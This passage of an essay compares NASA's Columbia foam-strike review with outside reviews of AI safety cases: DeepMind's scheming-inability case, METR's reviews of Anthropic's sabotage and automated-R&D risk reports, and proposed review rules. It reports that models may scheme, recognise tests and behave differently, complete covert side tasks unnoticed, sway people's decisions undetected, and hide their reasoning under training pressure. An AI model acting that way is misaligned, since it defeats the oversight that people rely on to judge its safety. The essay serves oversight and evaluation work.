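The second row would not show that the reviewers reasoned well, however, because all 792 dismissals could have been poorly reasoned but lucky. Accident rates can show whether the three problems predict harm, but someone has to examine the evidence the reviewers had to find out whether the dismissals were justified.

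A little evidence comes from cases that did not end in accidents. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that NASA did stop launching, sometimes for months, because of faulty wiring and cracked balls in the Ball Strut Tie Rod Assemblies. NASA could therefore act on a warning when the link between a fault and the loss of a mission was obvious, which fits the idea that it dismissed the foam and O-ring problems because the evidence about them was ambiguous. But NASA took these warnings seriously, so they provide little evidence about the warnings it rightly ignored.

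NASA also keeps a category for "high visibility close calls", in which nobody was hurt but someone might have been. After Starliner's first test flight, NASA counted about 24 since 2004, including a 2013 spacesuit leak that could have asphyxiated the astronaut Luca Parmitano. A study of these events would include hazards that did not end in death, but it would miss any that nobody recognised. Starliner's crewed flight also shows that the people who classify events can come under pressure over how they do it.

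A proper test would start with every anomaly that an organisation recorded over, say, ten years, including those it closed as harmless. Researchers would remove anything that reveals what happened later. Independent engineers would then judge whether the model was within its validated range, what data was missing, and whether the final summary matched the original analysis. The researchers would compare these judgements with the results only after the engineers had finished. Two engineers should rate each case separately, because if they often disagree about whether a caveat was lost, the category is too vague to test.

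Accidents are too rare to use as the outcome measure. In the first row of the table, only one accident would be expected among 100 dismissals, and it could fall in either group by chance. Damage found at inspection is far more common and can be measured on a scale. Researchers could measure the depth of erosion on the O-rings and count the spots where material is missing from a heat shield. They would also need inspections of parts that nobody was worried about, since otherwise a dismissed hazard that did no visible harm would count as a correct dismissal.

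Future reviews will be easier to judge because analysts can write down their predictions before the event. If they give a 10 per cent chance of damage on each of 100 occasions and inspectors then find it on 30, the analysts are overconfident, whatever reasons they gave. Draper noted in 1995 that people outside weather forecasting seldom compared their stated uncertainty with what happened. In a record of predictions and outcomes, NASA's prediction about the Orion shield would count in NASA's favour, and Boeing's assumption about pilots would count against Boeing. The record would also have to include engineers' predictions of damage that turned out to be wrong.

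## What do outside reviewers of AI safety assessments get to see, and what have they found?

AI developers now face reviews much like NASA's. Before a company deploys a new model, its staff may write a safety case or risk report to argue that the model is safe enough. They can cite tests in which the model failed at dangerous tasks, safeguards that limit what it or its users can do, or the judgement of people who have worked with it. Since the company wants to deploy the model, outsiders have reason to check the argument.

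Most outsiders can't check much. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. Published results rarely tell a reader exactly how the developer ran a test, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. (Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing.)

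The reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case worked almost entirely from published documents, while the reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports saw unpublished material and could question the company's staff.

### The DeepMind safety case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about "scheming", which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. It applied the argument to its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The argument has two premises:

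1. To cause severe harm, a model with such aims would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims, so DeepMind did not have to prove anything about them, which would have been much harder. It supported the second premise by testing the model on tasks that stood in for the two abilities, and it published the tests.

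The second premise can still hold if the tests are wrong about one ability, because it requires only that the model lack either stealth or awareness. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests are wrong about stealth and an independent 10 per cent chance that they are wrong about awareness. The chance that they are wrong about both is only 1 per cent. But if she also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the first premise is false, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79 per cent. Perfect tests would raise that only to 80 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer should closely examine the first premise, which nobody has tested.

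*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by a team of six. The team had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some members had never worked on a safety case. Each member spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified the meaning of its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team had little contact with the company.

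The team first read the case separately, so that nobody's doubts would influence anyone else's. Members then went through it step by step, looking for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step of the argument if they were true. They soon found that they lacked basic information, and they had to supply much of it themselves:

| What the published case lacked | What the reviewers did |
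|---|---|
| A definition of severe harm | Used their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident |
| A description of the system | Drew up a model with 11 components, including memory, tools and human overseers |
| A full analysis of how harm might arise | Worked out their own routes to harm, some of which involve no scheming |
| A rating of how serious a failure would be | Made a rough estimate with a scheme from the car industry, which pointed to a high rating |
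| An assessment of confidence in the main claim | Left it out, because they thought the argument had too many open doubts to rate |

Without a definition of how much harm counts as severe, nobody can check whether a model is unable to cause severe harm. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide whether a given harm is severe. The reviewers answered that, until society agrees, DeepMind has to say what scale of harm its safety case covers.

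The missing description of the system matters because DeepMind had tested only the language model, which is one of the 11 components in the reviewers' model of the system. In use, a language model may also have memory, tools and information about its surroundings, which can add to its capabilities. The case was for "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

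The reviewers also could not establish whether the case was meant to support a decision to use the model or was a piece of research. DeepMind cited it in the model's official documentation but later described its approach to this kind of risk as exploratory.

### Was the first premise true?

DeepMind argued that a harmful model would need exceptional stealth because ordinary oversight already stops all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging a company. Barrett and colleagues found two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460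 million.

Of the two incidents, only CrowdStrike clearly counts as severe, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both were also accidents, while DeepMind's safety case is about deliberate harm. Still, if one approved change can do that much damage by mistake, it is hard to see why doing the same on purpose should always require the stealth of the most skilled humans. The examples show that the premise needs evidence, though they don't refute it.

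DeepMind labelled its evidence for this part of the argument "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with human employees. For the claim that a model needs basic awareness of its situation, DeepMind cited expert consensus and two sources. The reviewers thought these showed only that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

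The second premise had better support, at least in a narrow form. For each claim, two members of the team asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in real use. They did not publish numbers, because the tests overlapped and any figures would have been highly subjective.

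A poor test score can be weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack the ability in real use. A model without the ability fails the test 95 per cent of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5 per cent of the time, a failure raises her confidence that the ability is absent from 50 to 95 per cent. If a model with the ability would fail half the time, because the test leaves out tools it would normally have, a failure raises her confidence only to 66 per cent.

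Barrett and colleagues concluded that the case had important gaps for such a high-stakes decision. They argued that behavioural tests alone cannot provide enough assurance when nobody understands how the model works inside. They added that aviation and nuclear power never rely on product testing alone, and also examine the organisation that makes the product. DeepMind had listed several defeaters, but had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

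These findings don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias, and people who look for faults in an argument usually find some. They also judged the case as if a decision depended on it, which may not have been true. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and thought the gaps reflected the state of the field.

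The review also came late. DeepMind had claimed that the case's conclusion would hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but the reviewers finished almost a year after the case's publication. They had many of their main doubts when they first read it. They wrote that closer contact with DeepMind would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing information, instead of spending weeks reconstructing it.

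### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models, had much closer contact with Anthropic. It first reviewed Anthropic's report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report on its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, a draft of its own internal review, and sample data from its tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide an ability. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

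One of METR's questions led Anthropic to find a mistake in its own report. Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relied partly on reading this text for signs of trouble. If developers penalise a model in training for what it writes in its reasoning, the text may come to look harmless without the model's behaviour improving. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Reviewers working from published documents could not have found this, because the relevant facts were in Anthropic's training records and Anthropic had not yet checked them properly.

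METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that it would notice if the model reasoned towards harmful aims. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. METR had to take some points on trust. For example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power went into training Opus 4 than into training earlier models.

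In February 2026 Anthropic shared a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes asking the company more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, "but not negligible", and raised two major objections. The first was that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave differently, so good behaviour in tests might not carry over to real use. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones.

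Private information did not always make METR more confident. Anthropic had reported an experiment in which Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task unnoticed when told to do so. Anthropic then told METR that the experiment had flaws and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had flaws nobody had caught.

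In its March summary of the review, METR (2026) also wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This resembles the argument from safe shuttle flights, and by the same arithmetic, five weeks without a major incident would not alone rule out a rate of about one every two weeks. The very large number of people who use such a model every week supports METR's argument, but most of their requests give the model no opportunity for serious sabotage, just as most shuttle flights did not test what happens when a block of foam hits the wing.

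### A sound conclusion on inadequate evidence

METR's sharpest criticism concerned a different risk, that AI could automate research and development (R&D) and so speed up progress dangerously. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even Anthropic's entry-level researchers. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence inadequate to establish this. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

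METR objected to the reasoning as well as the data. Anthropic had ruled out full automation of AI research, but METR noted that progress could also speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering and experiments while humans still chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other sciences. METR thought this was probably correct but said it needed an argument.

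METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field. This is a better use of a track record than the argument about sabotage, since people would probably notice if a model took over most of the work in a science. Columbia's engineers had also been roughly right about the tiles for reasons that did not support their conclusion. But METR pointed out the problem with Anthropic's reasoning, so anyone relying on the company's next report would know that the method needed improvement.

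The main reviews compare as follows:

| Reviewed | What reviewers saw | What the developer could do before publication | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case | Published documents and a clarification | Comment on a draft | Important gaps |
| Anthropic on Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers from staff | Check for confidential information | Risk very low |
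| Anthropic on Opus 4.6, sabotage | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Remove sensitive details or veto | Risk very low but not negligible |
| Anthropic on Opus 4.6, automated R&D | Unpublished supplement, survey questions, answers from staff | Remove sensitive details or veto | Risk very low, evidence inadequate |

The reviewers with more access reached more reassuring conclusions, but we can't tell from the table whether access caused this, because the two teams examined different companies, models and arguments. METR also judged the risk itself, while Barrett and colleagues judged only whether the argument was good enough.

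The veto could also make published reviews look more favourable than the full set. Anthropic did not use it, and METR was free to tell the public throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if a review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a review.

METR has since tried other arrangements. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a copy of METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. The companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. In a June progress report, METR (2026) also describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic,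 with access to its internal systems, testing the software that monitors its AI agents.

Such reviews are still optional. Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. A trust that helps oversee the company could have requested an outside review of the report but had not, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months.

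### When a model outgrows its tests

The foam that hit Columbia was far larger than anything used to test the damage model. AI developers have a similar problem because their AI models improve faster than the tests. Once an AI model passes nearly every task in a test, the results cannot show whether its abilities are slightly or far beyond the hardest task.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave values of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, and only the lowest is within the range METR considers reliable. Someone arguing that a model is too limited to be dangerous needs a trustworthy upper limit, and these tests could not provide one. METR said the figures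 were not robust, but anyone who later quotes one without that warning could mislead readers about the danger.

Anthropic had the same problem when Opus 4.6 passed most of its tests of autonomous work. The company turned to a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if Anthropic made modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1 per cent, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low.

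The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all had answered "unlikely", up to 17 per cent of its staff might still have disagreed, by the same kind of 95 per cent bound used for the shuttle's flights. METR had another doubt, because its own experiments had found that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

For misuse by humans, the model that needs testing is often a formula. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a hypothetical developer could estimate the harm that an AI assistant adds. Testers first measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then treats that time as a delay. If a person has 60 days for a harmful project and loses 20 of them to the safeguards, his chance of success is what it would be after 40 days with an unprotected assistant.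 After averaging over how much time people are willing to spend, the result is roughly:

Added harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × (chance of success with the protected assistant − chance with no assistant)

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, and the chance of success is 1 per cent without an assistant and 2 per cent with a protected assistant. The assistant adds one success a year. If the second figure is really 3 per cent, it adds two, so an error of one percentage point doubles the estimate. If there are ten attempts a year instead of 100, the estimate falls to a tenth. Real inputs would be much harder to determine, because nobody can watch a representative sample of such attempts.

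Clymer and colleagues say as much, calling their formula "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They list six assumptions, concede that some are false, and argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that attempts are independent, although one person who gets past the safeguards could tell others how. But the safety case's only evidence that the assumptions are conservative is "expert assessment". By contrast, Crater, the shuttle's damage model, had overpredicted the damage in a set of tests.

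In one simulation, all the safeguards suddenly fail and the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable limit. The hypothetical developer allows itself one month to respond, so it seems to have time to spare. But the three months come from example inputs, and a manager who heard only that number might mistake it for a measurement. Clymer and colleagues believe that an uncertain risk model is generally better than none. That is reasonable if the developer uses the formula to find which inputs matter most, but the developer should not rely on a precise result alone to decide whether to release an AI model.

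### Do caveats get lost here too?

The survey of 16 employees offers the best evidence that they do. Five of them did not answer "unlikely" at first. Three thought it likely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It later told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. The result changed as follows:

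| Source | Result |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 "unlikely", 3 "likely", 2 "already possible" |
| System card (the technical report on the model) | Gives the five dissenting answers and describes the follow-up |
| Sabotage risk report | "0 of 16" believed it |
| Risk report of February 2026 | "None of the participants believed" it |
| METR's correction | 15 put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer |

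Anthropic followed up with only the five employees whose answers implied more risk, and not the other 11, so the follow-up could move the result only toward lower risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. METR told Anthropic that the report's phrase "None of the participants believed" was inaccurate, and expected the company to correct the report.

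The original answers were public in the system card, but the later reports left out that almost a third of the participants had initially disagreed. METR was better placed to draw attention to the omitted doubts than Rodney Rocha had been during Columbia's flight, because it could compare the documents and publish the discrepancy.

In a smaller example from the DeepMind case, DeepMind wrote in its abstract that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming, but the formal claim in its diagram was that the model "could not" cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues point out that the diagram omits both "almost certainly" and the limitation to scheming. They understood that DeepMind had broadened the claim on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm in any case, but that would not explain why it also dropped "almost certainly".

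Developers sometimes add a missing caveat themselves. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its testers had tried to break one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

These examples all come from published documents. There seems to be no public evidence of whether doubts also disappear between the written summary and the decision to release a model. Developers have not published a record of a release decision like the transcript Columbia's investigators had, so the people who approved Opus 4.6 may have known about the five dissenting answers or may have heard only "0 of 16".

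### Who can demand the data?

Barrett and colleagues could not compel DeepMind to share anything, and METR got what Anthropic agreed to share. Governments can demand more. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by issuing binding requests for information. If that information is not enough, it can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A company that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little of what they find.

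How useful such a power is depends on the questions officials ask. A request for all test results would not have revealed the training pressure METR uncovered, because Anthropic did not know about it until somebody asked for details. Officials will need people with enough expertise to notice when an answer looks too simple.

Illinois has chosen to require audits by law. How much an audit adds depends on what the auditors can see. Auditors who receive only published documents will be in much the same position as the DeepMind reviewers.

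In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could ask questions while a decision is still open, which the DeepMind reviewers could not do. But both commitments are voluntary, so the companies can limit the access or end it. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it, and those who work beside its staff for months may start to share the staff's assumptions.

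### Where the comparison with Columbia fails

Nobody had a picture of Columbia's wing during its flight, but an AI developer may already have the information a reviewer lacks. Barrett and colleagues could say only that they had not seen a detailed description of DeepMind's system or an analysis of its possible harms. DeepMind may well have both. In such cases someone has to disclose the data rather than collect it, and an outsider may learn something from the developer's choice to withhold it. The same company can withhold some data and lack other data, however. Anthropic did not know about the eleven-month gap in its safeguard, so it could not have told a reviewer about it.

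Engineers studying the foam also had physics to rely on, and could check their calculations by firing foam at tiles. When Columbia's engineers extrapolated beyond their tests, they could say which quantities mattered and roughly how. AI researchers have no agreed theory for calculating from a model's test scores what it will do with new tools, in a different setting, over several weeks. Reviewers may disagree about whether "situational awareness" is one ability or several, and about whether a given task measures it at all.

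Foam also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. If an AI model can recognise a test and behave differently, more tests of the same kind may not reduce the doubt. Researchers would first have to find out how often this happens and how much it changes the results.

Some differences make the AI reviewer's job easier. NASA could barely spare two leading-edge panels for its tests, whereas a developer can run the same model thousands of times and give outsiders a copy to test. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also restrict access to it or withdraw it if new evidence appears, which NASA could not do once Columbia was in orbit. An initial mistake is therefore less dangerous, provided that somebody keeps checking the model after its release and the harm has not already been done.

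## Which rules of review would make an unjustified dismissal harder?

The engineers who analysed Columbia's foam strike had written down most of the facts that undermined their finding before their briefing on 24 January 2003. A rule that required only more analysis would therefore have changed little. A useful rule has to make it hard for reviewers to close a question before anyone has addressed such facts.

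Safety engineers, accident investigators and reviewers of AI systems have proposed rules of this kind. In the order in which a review would need them, they are:

1. State the decision, and who has to prove what.
2. Form a view before reading the developer's.
3. Compare the model's inputs with its validated range.
4. List the defeaters.
5. Give every request for data an owner, a reply and a stated conclusion if it fails.
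6. Keep the confidence statement attached to the finding.
7. Give dissent a channel of its own.
8. Have a named person accept the residual risk.

Several such rules come from Assurance 2.0, a method that the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for building and checking safety cases. It divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence, and aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes three ways that assurance can fail. People can address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the right ones, or communicate their claims badly. Columbia's review failed in all three ways. The engineers concentrated on the tiles and relied on a formula far outside the range in which it had been tested, and their findings reached the managers through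 a three-minute summary.

### Before anyone reads the analysis

Reviewers should begin by recording what they have to decide. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers put this in writing, along with how long the safety case should hold, what evidence would overturn it, and which changes to the system would invalidate it.

The record should also state what happens if nobody can prove either safety or danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked readers to imagine a manager saying, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." Nobody can prove that nothing will go wrong, so this demand needs a threshold. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) suggest that an AI developer argue that the chance of a catastrophe over a fixed period is below a limit such as 0.1 per cent, with lower limits for worse outcomes.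 The length of the period matters as much as the limit, because 0.1 per cent per month allows about 1.2 per cent a year. If ten developers each just met that monthly limit and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 11 per cent.

Reviewers should then write down how they think harm might arise, how serious it would be, and which parts of the argument are weakest before they read the developer's view on these questions, as the DeepMind reviewers recommend. At the end of their project, the DeepMind reviewers went back to the notes each member had made on first reading. The more experienced members had spotted more of the problems, but the team had failed to follow up a few of the first doubts. One was that the case treated scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, although a model might be partly able to do it.

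Columbia's engineers lost track of their first impression in much the same way. On 17 January the Mission Evaluation Room logged a strike on the wing's leading edge, but the briefing a week later was mostly about tiles.

### Comparing the model with its tests

A reviewer can check a damage model by writing each input next to the range that the tests covered. This takes minutes, but it fails if the reviewer leaves out the input that matters, which for Columbia was the foam's volume. It can also fail when every input is within range but the combination is untested, for instance if engineers have tested large pieces only at low speed and small ones only at high speed.

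NASA has made such checks part of a formal standard, NASA-STD-7009. Work on it began in May 2005 as one of the agency's many responses to the Columbia accident (Babula, Bertch and colleagues, *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*). NASA issued a permanent version in 2008 and the current version, *Standard for Models and Simulations*, in 2024. The standard's main purpose is to make sure that people making critical decisions learn how credible a model's results are.

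Under NASA-STD-7009B, engineers rate a model from 0 to 4 on several factors, including validation. According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a glossary entry by the software company Validas, level 0 means insufficient evidence. Level 4 for validation means that all the model's outputs compare well with data from the real system over its full range of operation. *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Green and colleagues, describes an early design of the scale that kept the required level separate from the achieved level so that a manager could see any shortfall.

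A rating only makes sense for a particular use of a model. Engineers could have rated Crater above 0 for small debris, because they had tests to compare it with. For foam as large as the piece that hit Columbia, they would probably have had to enter 0, since their only comparison was one strike at an uncertain angle. NASA (2026) has drafted a new handbook for the standard with an appendix on "use statements", which should help engineers distinguish such uses.

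*Trustworthiness in Simulation*, published by the simulation software company ESRD, points out that the charts recommended for reporting the ratings are ordinal, so they rank models without measuring the distance between them. A manager who sees a 0 learns that the evidence is missing, which is more than Columbia's managers heard about Crater. But the ratings are not probabilities, so she does not learn how likely the wing is to fail.

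### Looking for ways the argument could fail

Under Assurance 2.0, a defeater (a doubt about the argument) stays on the list until somebody refutes it, removes it by changing the system or the argument, or accepts it as a residual doubt after assessing the risk. In the DeepMind review, two members each took one branch of the argument, questioned every step, and then criticised each other's work.

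A long list of doubts needs an order of priority. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking how far each doubt would lower confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove right, and how much work it would take to resolve. By these criteria, the possibility that foam had hit Columbia's RCC belonged at the top, and uncertainty about the foam's exact density belonged near the bottom.

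Reviewers can also write out the full case against a safety case. The DeepMind reviewers wrote three "counter-cases", each attacking something the safety case depended on. One challenged its reliance on human oversight, based partly on DeepMind's own finding that models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time. Clymer and colleagues similarly want regulators to put advanced AI systems "on trial" by reading "risk cases" alongside safety cases.

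*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases wanted them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This objection may confuse two ideas that are both called "risk case". In 2009 the Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft, proposed the term as a new name for a shorter and plainer safety case. If that is what the ministry rejected, its decision is a poor guide to whether opponents should write a case of their own.

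A more serious problem is that opponents may not believe what they are arguing. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that someone who truly held a minority view stimulated a group's thinking more than someone told to play devil's advocate. A good risk case therefore needs writers who suspect that something is wrong. Several of Columbia's engineers had such suspicions, but nobody asked them to write a risk case.

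### Requests that cannot quietly disappear

The Debris Assessment Team never got a direct answer to its request for pictures. A few short entries in the review record could prevent this. Whoever requests data writes down which decision it could change, who must answer, and by when. Before they know the answer, the reviewers write down what they will conclude if the data does not arrive. For Columbia, they could have written, "Without pictures, we cannot rule out damage to the RCC."

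The case for this rule comes mainly from what happened to Columbia's requests, but safety engineers already follow parts of the rule. Feakins and colleagues describe hazard logs linked to a tracking system that allocates actions for each unacceptable risk. The DeepMind reviewers want a developer that has to keep evidence secret to disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Outsiders can then tell whether someone is withholding the missing evidence or nobody has it.

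If engineers keep asking for the same data, it is simpler to collect it every time. When shuttle flights resumed in 2005, crews inspected the heat shield using cameras and lasers on a boom, so engineers no longer had to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for an initial inspection.

### How much confidence to report

A finding is different from the confidence in it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, the finding is "sunny" and the confidence is 95 per cent.

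They tried to calculate confidence for a small piece of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole, they needed to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each component, by either of two methods:

Product: 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Sum of doubts: 1 − (7 × 0.007) ≈ 0.95

The first method assumes that the components are independent. The second adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a lower limit on confidence whether or not the components are independent. With 5 per cent doubt about each component, the first method gives 70 per cent confidence and the second gives 65 per cent. A case with 50 components would need about 99.9 per cent confidence in each.

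Few people can judge whether they are 99.3 or 98 per cent sure of something, yet using 98 per cent for each component would lower the total to 87 per cent. Barrett and his co-authors concede that such precision would be very hard to reach. They tried to make the estimates less subjective by using language models in place of experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting and combining expert estimates. Other people can repeat this procedure, but the estimates it produces can still be wrong.

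Two easier ways to gain confidence are to find several different arguments for the same claim and to make a weaker claim. For example, a developer can defend "the chance of damage above this amount is at most this percentage" more easily than "there is no cyber risk".

Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend showing confidence levels to executives in pictures instead of text where possible, because many executives have little technical background. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, by contrast, admired the US Navy's nuclear reactor program, where contractors had to submit their recommendations in formal written reports after peer review and could not substitute slides. Whichever form managers get, the main doubt should be in the same sentence as the finding, so that nobody repeats the finding and accidentally leaves out the doubt.

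### Dissent and signatures

NASA's safety staff had trouble dissenting because the shuttle program paid for much of their work. One division chief at Johnson Space Center also represented the center, the program and headquarters in the safety process, so NASA relied on him to assess his own activities independently.

The Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and not responsible for cost or schedule. It alone would grant waivers from technical requirements and decide what counts as an anomaly, and it would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Under this arrangement, the shuttle program could not have decided by itself in October 2002 to treat the foam loss as an "action" instead of an anomaly.

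NASA gave its chief engineer the job of technical authority and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical officials. In 2003 it founded the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which runs its own tests and analyses of problems in other programs. NASA's management rules now include a formal dissent process that lets someone who disagrees with a decision take the objection to a higher level.

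A channel for dissent is of little use if nobody expects dissent. Leaders in the Navy's reactor program ask for minority opinions, and if there are none, the managers have to do the critical examination themselves. Under this rule, Linda Ham would have had to raise technical questions herself on 24 January, when she asked for questions and heard no technical ones.

The last entry in the record is the name of the person who accepts the remaining risk. In established safety practice, according to Feakins and colleagues, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. Under the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", the owner may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. The DeepMind reviewers want safety cases to be written in the organisation's name rather than by individual employees,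 because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism. An organisation can be the author of the safety case while one person remains answerable for accepting the risk.

NASA used both of these rules in June 2006. Its chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off another part of the external tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to fly anyway. The two officials did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the heat shield was damaged. Discovery landed safely, which shows little about whether Griffin was right. Everyone knew who had objected and why, and who had made the decision.

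An accepted risk should have an expiry date, because approvals lose their value when there are too many. By 2003 the shuttle program had granted 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. More than 1,100 of those waivers, over 36 per cent, had gone ten years without review.

### A review record for the Crater result

Using only what people at NASA and its contractors knew by 23 January, a completed record might have looked like this:

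| Entry | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and burden of proof | Whether Columbia can re-enter without an inspection. Anyone who says yes must show that the wing is sound | Agreed |
| Independent view | The first log entry and a contractor's email put the strike on the leading edge | Conflicts with the focus on tiles |
| Validated range | Foam of up to 1,920 cubic inches, tests of up to 3 | Outside |
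| Defeaters | No test shows that the dense tile layer survives. The only formula for RCC predicts penetration at 21 degrees | Both open |
| Data request | Pictures of the wing. Without them, RCC damage cannot be ruled out | Not obtained |
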